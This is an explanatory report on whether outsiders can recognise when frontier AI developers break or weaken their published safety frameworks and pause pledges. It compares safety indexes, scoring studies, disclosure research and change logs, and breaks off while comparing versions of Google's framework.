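# Making Breaches of Frontier AI Safety Commitments Clear to Non-Experts

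## What do frontier AI companies promise, and what counts as breaking a promise?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are usually called frontier developers. Since September 2023, many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its own models. Severe risks are those on the scale of a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, carries out major cyberattacks or escapes its developer's control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

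Developers wrote these policies voluntarily, and at first nobody outside the companies could enforce them. Any force they had came from the chance that outsiders would notice a breach and hold it against the company. Outsiders can do that only if the breach is legible, meaning that a person without technical training can understand and judge it. Many breaches are not legible, partly because of what the companies wrote in their policies.

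### What a safety framework contains

The nonprofit METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model gained them. Developers run tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the company restricts what users can get the model to do and tightens security so that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Nine policies also set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. A promise to halt release or development if safeguards are not ready is called a pause pledge.

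A typical promise ties an action to a test result. For example, the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted says that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider who knew the test result and what OpenAI did could in principle compare them, but this is difficult because OpenAI decides what "meaningful" and "sufficiently" mean.

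These separate policies became a joint promise in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits signatories to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which bears directly on how clear a breach is.

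By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, showed none for six others: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

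### Four kinds of breach

People use the word "breach" for several different things a company might do, and it helps to distinguish them. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | A promised document or action has not appeared by the promised date. | A company promises a risk report by March 1, and on March 2 there is none. |
| Plain violation | The company's conduct contradicts the clear text of a commitment. | A company promises outside testing before every release, then releases a model that no outsider has tested. |
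| Disputed reading | Outsiders call the conduct a violation, and the company replies that its text allows it. | A company promises to test every "major" model, skips one, and calls that model minor. |
| Weakening revision | The company changes its text to promise less, so that its later conduct no longer violates it. | A company changes "we will pause" to "we may pause" a week before a release that would have required a pause. |

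Anyone can spot a missed deadline. A plain violation is just as simple to describe, but detecting one requires knowing what the company did, and much of that happens in private.

Alleged breaches are harder for a non-expert to judge when the dispute is about a commitment's wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods.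 OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, read the same passage and found no ambiguity. Gallagher is a critic of the companies, but whether or not she is right, no independent body exists to decide which reading is correct before a model is released.

A company breaks a promise when its conduct contradicts the text in force at the time, so weakening a commitment is not, strictly speaking, a breach, and neither is later conduct that the new text permits. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, and the Seoul signatories expressly kept the right to change their approaches so long as they gave their reasons in public. This right is reasonable because the science is young and a rule written in 2023 may turn out to rely on the wrong measure.

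Critics still count changing a commitment as a failure. Gallagher lists "changing the rules" alongside evading and ignoring them, and the main example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its core commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Critics reason that a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so a company that can rewrite the promise at that point never really bound itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has defended the change by arguing that the old rules put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. That is a serious reply, because a strict rule that people quietly bend may be worse than a looser one that they follow honestly. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because people who relied on the original promise have lost it and may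 not know.

### What the law adds

Legislators have begun to turn voluntary promises into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act creates the same duty from January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026). In the European Union, the duty comes from the AI Act, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code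 of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, which is not the same as publishing it. Fines for infringing the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission gained the power to impose them on August 2, 2026 (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026).

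For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine comes to €600 million, against $1 million for a violation in California. But the American laws make breaches easier to recognize, because a company commits an offense by failing to follow its own framework, and nobody has to prove that harm resulted. Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires an independent third-party audit, though the framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

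Under these state laws, each company still writes most of the text it must obey. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends this as a way to draw on the companies' expertise while government checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026) also argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company can limit its legal exposure by writing less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law and kept its detailed policy as a voluntary one. To judge whether Anthropic has broken a promise, a reader therefore first needs to know which document contains it.

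### Why outsiders struggle to judge compliance

The most systematic evidence on the wording comes from Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 35%. Their comments on the language are more useful here than the scores.

Much of the language is discretionary. For major steps such as pausing development, most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they often do not make clear who makes the final decision. A company that says it may consider a pause keeps its promise even if it considers one and then continues development. Some companies measure their risk relative to what competitors are doing, so their standard can fall without any change to the written policy.

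The thresholds have a similar weakness. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether the same test result is severe. The company usually has more information than either of them, and it has an interest in the answer.

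Companies also promise protections that do not exist yet. They tend to commit to "developing" safeguards without yet specifying them, and for the risk of losing control of a model, they mostly describe open research questions. An outsider cannot check whether a company has put a safeguard in place if the company has never said what it is.

Together, these habits mean that less conduct counts as a clear violation. Conduct that would contradict a precise commitment is at worst open to dispute under a loosely worded one. The problem extends to the law, as Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own practice than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

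Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company with a vague framework may still behave well. Some of the texts have also changed since the study. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be a sensible response to technical uncertainty. A company that cannot yet measure a danger would be foolish to promise an exact number. But a reader outside the company cannot tell honest uncertainty from a convenient loophole, because both result in the same wording.

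### From a breach to a penalty

Several more things have to happen before a company faces any consequences for even a clear breach. This idea comes from research on disclosure laws, above all *Full Disclosure* (2007) by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, which studied rules that make organizations publish facts about their products and practices, such as nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades. It argues that publication alone changes little, and that people also have to take in the information and use it in decisions they already make, while the organization has to notice their changed behavior and respond to it.

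Their account starts with an organization that the law compels to disclose. Frontier developers seldom announce their own breaches, so the chain for AI promises has to start earlier, and it runs through six links:

1. Someone detects the breach.
2. The audience notices it.
3. The audience understands it.
4. The audience blames the company.
5. The audience can act on its blame.
6. The company changes course.

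Even outsiders who watch closely may be unable to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model, with far higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety checks. A week afterward Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Outsiders can't confirm or rule this out without access to Google's records.

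The public may never learn of a breach that somebody has detected. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations to the state Attorney General, but it exempts their reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries. People who do hear of a breach may not understand it, or they may understand it and excuse the company because its rivals do the same or because its own reading of the text sounds reasonable. A company that suffers for a broken promise might keep the next one, or it might make fewer promises.

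Each link depends on the one before it, so moderate weaknesses add up quickly. If each of the six links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Making breaches easier to understand strengthens one link, so it might have a disappointing effect if the others stay weak.

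The fifth link depends on who the audience is. Customers can switch suppliers, and business customers can write safety terms into their contracts. Investors can press management or sell their shares. Journalists cannot punish a company directly, but they can question it and report the answers to people who can. Voters have the least direct influence, because they must first persuade a legislator to care. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state Attorney General can bring a case against a company for violating its framework, so a citizen who spots a clear violation can complain but cannot sue.

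Legislators can change what counts as a breach. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development. If California adopts them, a developer that falls short of those standards will have broken a public rule, whatever its own framework allows.

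## Can a letter grade show that a promise was broken?

Most people learn to read letter grades at school, so a reader who has never heard of a capability threshold can still see that a company with a D is doing worse than one with a B. Several groups have published safety indexes, which score or grade frontier developers on their safety practices. The most prominent one that uses letters is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies.

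### How evidence becomes a letter

The institute's staff first choose which companies and practices to cover. For the July edition, they chose nine companies, mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard, and 37 indicators. Each indicator covers one practice, such as letting unaffiliated experts test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. The domains range from four indicators in Safety Frameworks to ten in Information Sharing.

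The staff then gather evidence from company documents, test results and news reports, and send each company a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. The staff put this material into grading sheets, which they gave to seven outside reviewers on June 3, 2026. Six of the reviewers are academics who work on AI or its governance, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

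Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise and gives each company one letter per domain. The sheets define each letter in absolute terms. In Current Harms, for example, an A requires that a company have no meaningful safety failures, while a C allows occasional moderate ones. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat a single indicator as decisive while another barely considers it.

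Each letter has a number: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and zero for an F, with pluses and minuses in between. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, and then averages the six domains:

Overall score = (Risk Assessment + Current Harms + Safety Frameworks + Existential Safety + Governance and Accountability + Information Sharing) ÷ 6

The institute appears to convert the score back into a letter by choosing the highest letter whose value the score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. But one sentence in the institute's own report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, which is what rounding to the nearest letter would produce.

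The institute acknowledges that its evidence is mostly public, so it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It also acknowledges that it cannot check what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and that letting experts weigh indicators as they see fit makes their grades less consistent. Readers see the average grade and some anonymous comments, but individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

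Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Some indicators reflect that outlook, such as whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could reasonably decline to do either without breaking a promise.

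### The July 2026 grades

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies. Six of its eight reviewers stayed for the new edition, and one new reviewer joined. The table compares the two editions, with the score behind each overall letter grade in brackets.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
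|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

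These are the latest grades. The Future of Life Institute has usually published grades twice a year, but on December 2, 2026 its home page listed the July edition among its recent projects and no winter edition.

In the written findings of the July edition, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. By their account, Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the Future of Life Institute's public web version, Russell adds that companies once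 committed to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, and now plan to release them even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

A reader who saw only the letter grades would have learned none of this. Of the four companies the reviewers criticized, two had a higher Safety Frameworks grade than in December, one had the same grade and one had a lower one. OpenAI is a weak test because the framework the reviewers criticized dates from April 2025 and was already in force when the earlier panel did its grading. The other three had published new versions of their frameworks after the December edition's evidence cutoff.

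### Why a dropped pledge disappears in the average

A company's overall letter grade will often stay the same when its Safety Frameworks grade, which covers its promises, falls by a full letter. This is partly because each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score. A fall from a B to a C in Safety Frameworks lowers the overall score by one sixth of a point, or about 0.17, which is about half the usual gap of 0.3 or 0.4 between neighboring grades.

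A single promise affects the grade even less. The Safety Frameworks domain has four indicators (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance), and a pause pledge is only one thing a reviewer might look for in them. If a reviewer weighs the four equally and marks one down by a full letter, the domain grade falls by a quarter of a letter and the overall score by 1 ÷ 24, or about 0.04. The effect is smaller still if only one of several reviewers does this.

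Anthropic provides a natural test, because the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, between the two editions, without the old commitment to pause that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Its overall grade was C+ before and C+ after, and its score fell by 0.01. The domain grades moved in both directions:

| Domain | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
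|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | B- | B |
| Information Sharing | A- | B+ |

The Safety Frameworks grade went up, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. But averaging would also have hidden a fall. If the July reviewers had given Anthropic a D+ in Safety Frameworks instead of a B-, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.23, to roughly 2.43, still a C+. Its overall grade would have dropped a step only if its Safety Frameworks grade had fallen to about an F. Anthropic kept its C+ just after removing its best-known promise, while OpenAI, whose framework had not changed, dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03.

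The rise has several possible causes. The new policy dropped the pledge but added things the reviewers liked, including a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. Only five of the nine companies have published a framework, and the reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. The change in the panel may also have shifted the average. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers who criticized the retreat also marked Anthropic down for it.

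The B- doesn't show whether the company broke or weakened a promise, because the reviewers grade each text against an absolute standard, not against what the company said earlier. The grade may still be a sensible judgment of quality. If the newer framework, with outside reviews and no pause pledge, does more for safety than the older one, with a pledge and no reviews, it deserves the higher grade.

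Among the weakest companies in the index, each one that broke its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework got the same grades for safety frameworks and for adherence to the Seoul commitments as a company that had never signed them. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral both made that promise, and neither has published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't published one either, but Stelling and colleagues note that they never signed the commitments. In Safety Frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D-, while Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F. On the Information Sharing indicator for adherence to the Seoul commitments, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D, while Mistral and DeepSeek both got a D-.

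### Grading the promise and grading the conduct

A company that follows a vague policy can deserve the same low grade as one that ignores a strict policy. Anyone designing a grade has to decide whether it measures the policy's quality or the company's compliance with it. Most existing schemes measure quality.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of their 65 criteria. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, and 50% means that it addresses it with important gaps. They combined the scores using weights they chose themselves. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any competitor had already adopted on each criterion, which suggests that low scores do not simply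 reflect the limits of the science.

This method is clearly better than letter grades for tracking promises because the scorers gave "we may consider" fewer points than "we will", so a company that softens its wording loses points on that criterion. They also published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it. But as with letter grades, a single change is hard to see in the total. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company whose score on one criterion fell from 75% to 25% would lose less than one percentage point overall. The published scores also don't reflect Anthropic's rewrite, because SaferAI scored the version from May 2025.

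SaferAI graded only the framework documents. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A score based on the framework includes credit for the commitment but no penalty for the breach. The scorers concede that their method could overrate companies that promise a lot and deliver little. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

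*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, comes closer to the question of compliance. It proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators, and grades each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Some criteria concern how well a framework would work if the company followed it. Others concern whether the company is likely to follow it, for example whether its commitments are feasible and whether employees have reason to comply. Outsiders could apply the rubric through surveys, audits, or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own. But the grades would only forecast compliance, and a company with good arrangements can still break its commitments. The paper doesn't grade any company, and SaferAI's study was partly an attempt to turn proposals like this into actual scores.

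Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch took a broader approach, scoring companies in percentages on many kinds of safety practice, including their research. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) introduced a rebuilt version that let readers click on any score to see the evidence behind it. Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly regarded the site as a collection of information. One reader asked why, then, it had so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers said that they helped people find the interesting parts of a large amount of text.

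Both sides of that exchange have a point. A percentage helps a specialist decide where to look, but it means little to a non-expert, because nobody has experience of what a company that scores 37% does. The site is also out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated it on September 15, 2025, five months before Anthropic's rewrite. A scorecard that depends on one person stops recording breaches when that person moves on, and the old scores stay on the page.

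*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to grading companies on whether they kept their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on capabilities. Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored one point on a question if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

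OpenAI scored highest at 83%, which corresponds to 25 of the 30 questions. Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero in this scheme can stand for a broken promise, a kept promise that nobody can verify, or a promise that made little sense for the company, so the sixteen companies did not necessarily break about half of their promises. Except for the commitment on public reporting, they had never agreed to publish proof, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the companies largely do not develop models, so a promise about weights hardly applied to them. The wording of the commitments was also a problem. One question asked whether the company "advances AI safety research", which a company could satisfy by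 doing very little. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled and require companies to publish it.

With those changes, their method could be applied to the companies' own frameworks. A scorer would copy out each commitment and record whether the company had kept it, broken it or published too little for anyone to tell. The third option would keep the scorer from counting missing information as either a breach or compliance. The scorer would have to use the text as it stood when the company made the promise, since otherwise a company could improve its record by deleting commitments it was about to break.

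OpenAI currently has 83% for its White House commitments, 33% for its framework and a C from the Future of Life Institute. All three grades are defensible, but they answer different questions, and a non-expert has no easy way to know that. The rankings conflict too. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at written commitments, while AI Lab Watch looked at much else. Because the scores vary this much, a company can usually find a flattering one to quote.

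### What the grades have changed so far

There is little evidence that a grade has caused a company to do anything. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey behind the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now take part, after little interest at first. He is describing his own project, and participation has not grown lately. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December edition and five of nine for the July one, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

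The best candidate for a documented change is Anthropic's whistleblower policy. In December 2025 the institute reported that Anthropic had shared details of the policy and promised to release a public version soon. By July 2026 Anthropic had done so, and its Governance and Accountability grade had risen from B- to B. The index may have helped, since it gives companies credit for publishing these policies. But the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 took effect in the same period, and Anthropic may have been responding to those instead.

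Publishing a whistleblower policy is also easier than restoring a pause pledge. Because the index averages six domains, a company can offset a lower score in one by raising its score in another, and it will naturally start with the easiest improvements. The July edition recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing, alongside requests for more precise thresholds and stronger safeguards for military use. The scoring doesn't make the recommendation about the pledge more urgent than the others.

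Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index unfairly penalizes companies like itself that publish their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the benchmarks, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights.

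The news coverage suggests that the report's written findings did more than its letter grades to make the weakened pledges known. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) opened with Anthropic's first place and the industry's general failure to deal with existential threats. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the American public radio program Here & Now, opened with the companies quietly backing away from their safety protocols, and Axios did much the same. Three stories are too few to prove a pattern, but the two outlets that reported broken promises got that from a sentence in the report. AFP used the grades to report a ranking, in which the company with the most conspicuous broken pledge came first.

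### What simple grades did for restaurants and investment funds

Other fields have used grades for much longer, and a well-known example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to post a card near the entrance showing the letter grade from their latest health inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the eighties and a C for the seventies. Inspectors had visited restaurants before that, but customers rarely saw the results.

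Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They found that after the cards appeared, inspection scores rose and customers began to pay attention to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. For years, people who favored disclosure used this study as their best evidence that a simple grade can make businesses safer.

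Later research overturned the health result. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced its cards, so illness was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. Using the same analysis, they also found the same apparent improvement in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

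The reanalysis was about illness, so customers may still prefer restaurants with an A. But it weakens the most important claim, that visible grades lead to safer conduct. Inspection scores are poor evidence for that claim, because an inspector who knows that a B will hurt a restaurant may be tempted to round an 89 up to a 90.

The evidence that people respond to simple ratings is stronger in finance. In March 2016 Morningstar, which rates investment funds, began to publish a sustainability rating of one to five globes for funds that together held more than $8 trillion. The ratings arrived suddenly and covered most of the market, so Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman could use the launch as a natural experiment in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019). They compared the money flowing into and out of similar funds with different ratings. Funds with the lowest rating lost more than $12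 billion, and funds with the highest gained more than $24 billion.

Funds rated one or five globes saw large flows, while the ratings in between had little effect. In experiments by Hartzmark and Sussman, people also expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. So people acted on the label, but they also took it as a sign of returns, which it did not measure.

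If buyers of AI behave like these investors, they won't notice a move from C+ to C, or the difference between Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades. The F grades might have some effect. A customer might also take an A for safety policies as a sign that a model is reliable or that its maker keeps promises. No company has come close to an A, so nobody has seen this happen.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that many kinds of mandated disclosure, including loan documents, medical consent forms and online terms, usually fail. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice, read, understand and use it. Each of those steps often goes wrong. People also face more disclosures than they could study, and most do not want to study them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying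 disclosures does not solve the problem, because the underlying decision is still complicated and a short summary has to leave out much of what matters.

A letter grade avoids some of these problems because it takes almost no effort to read and the company being graded does not write it. The AI Safety Index is also aimed partly at legislators and journalists, who have more reason than an ordinary customer to study the details. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about complexity fits the Anthropic case well. The C+ combined six domains and 37 indicators, and the summary left out the broken pledge, among other things.

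### Which of those conditions AI grades share

Grades seem to influence people most when they see the grade as they choose, a bad choice would hurt them personally, and a better-graded alternative is easy to get. The two established schemes and the two newer ones compare as follows.

| | Los Angeles hygiene cards | Morningstar globes | AI Safety Index | Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
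| Where people see it | At the restaurant's entrance | Beside other information about the fund | In a report and in news stories | On a website for comparing models |
| What it measures | Hygiene at the latest inspection | Sustainability of the fund's holdings | A company's safety policies and practices | How a model responds to harmful and harmless requests |
| Who bears the risk | The customer | Mostly other people | Mostly other people | Mostly other people |
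| Are better-graded alternatives available? | Usually, nearby | Usually, among many funds | None above C+ | Yes, for some uses |

The scheme in the last column is only days old. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched it on December 1 on a site where people already compare AI models, so it meets the condition that the AI Safety Index most obviously fails. The scheme combines four public tests with one of the company's own. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar topics, giving more weight to the refusals. It deliberately begins with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and mass-casualty weapons.

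This kind of score would help a business judge a product it is about to buy. It does not measure whether the developer kept its promises, and a company could delete every commitment in its framework without lowering its score. The name may add to the confusion, because two different measures are now called a Safety Index and a developer could do well on one and badly on the other.

Such a site could easily display a promise-keeping grade, but getting people to care about it would be harder. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade may get sick that night, whereas a customer who ignores a broken safety pledge will probably get the same service as before. If the pledge turns out to have mattered, the harm will fall on customers and non-customers alike. The Morningstar study is somewhat encouraging, since investors moved billions of dollars over something that mostly affects other people,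 though some of them apparently also expected to profit.

The shortage of alternatives is a bigger obstacle. A diner put off by a C can walk down the street to a restaurant with an A. A customer who wanted to leave Anthropic because it dropped its pause pledge would find that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the next three companies in the index, had weakened theirs as well. Z.ai and Mistral are further down the list, but neither has published a framework.

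## Would a standard change log expose a weakened framework?

A change log is a dated record of what changed in a document and why. Software companies publish them with new releases to show users what works differently. A log attached to a safety framework would record how a company's promises have changed since last year, which a letter grade averages away.

While Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were scoring frameworks, Google DeepMind and xAI each replaced theirs, and both new versions scored lower on several criteria. The scorers could see that the wording had become looser, but not why. Either company might have learned that an old rule was badly calibrated, trimmed the public document while keeping the stricter practice in-house, or wanted to get out of a promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without a log that gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening,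 and that this matters most when a change comes just before an important release.

### What Google and xAI changed

Google published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on February 4, 2025, and version 3.0 (2025) on September 22. The table shows the main changes for which SaferAI took points off. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
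|---|---|---|
| Threshold for models that speed up AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Threshold for help with major cyberattacks | Cuts attackers' costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | Gives "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough) after release | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
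| Internal reviewers | Names three councils as examples | "the appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals' models in release decisions | No provision | Google may count its own added risk as low if similar models have few protections |

The research threshold deserves the closest look because a model that accelerates AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Version 2.0 gave outsiders a number and a period to check against. The number was only an example, so removing it doesn't strictly permit anything new, but critics lose a figure they would have quoted. Losing the fixed period may matter more, because Google no longer specifies which years set the baseline. Suppose AI progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 1.5 units in 2025. Doubling the old baseline means 2 units a year, while doubling the 2025 rate means 3.

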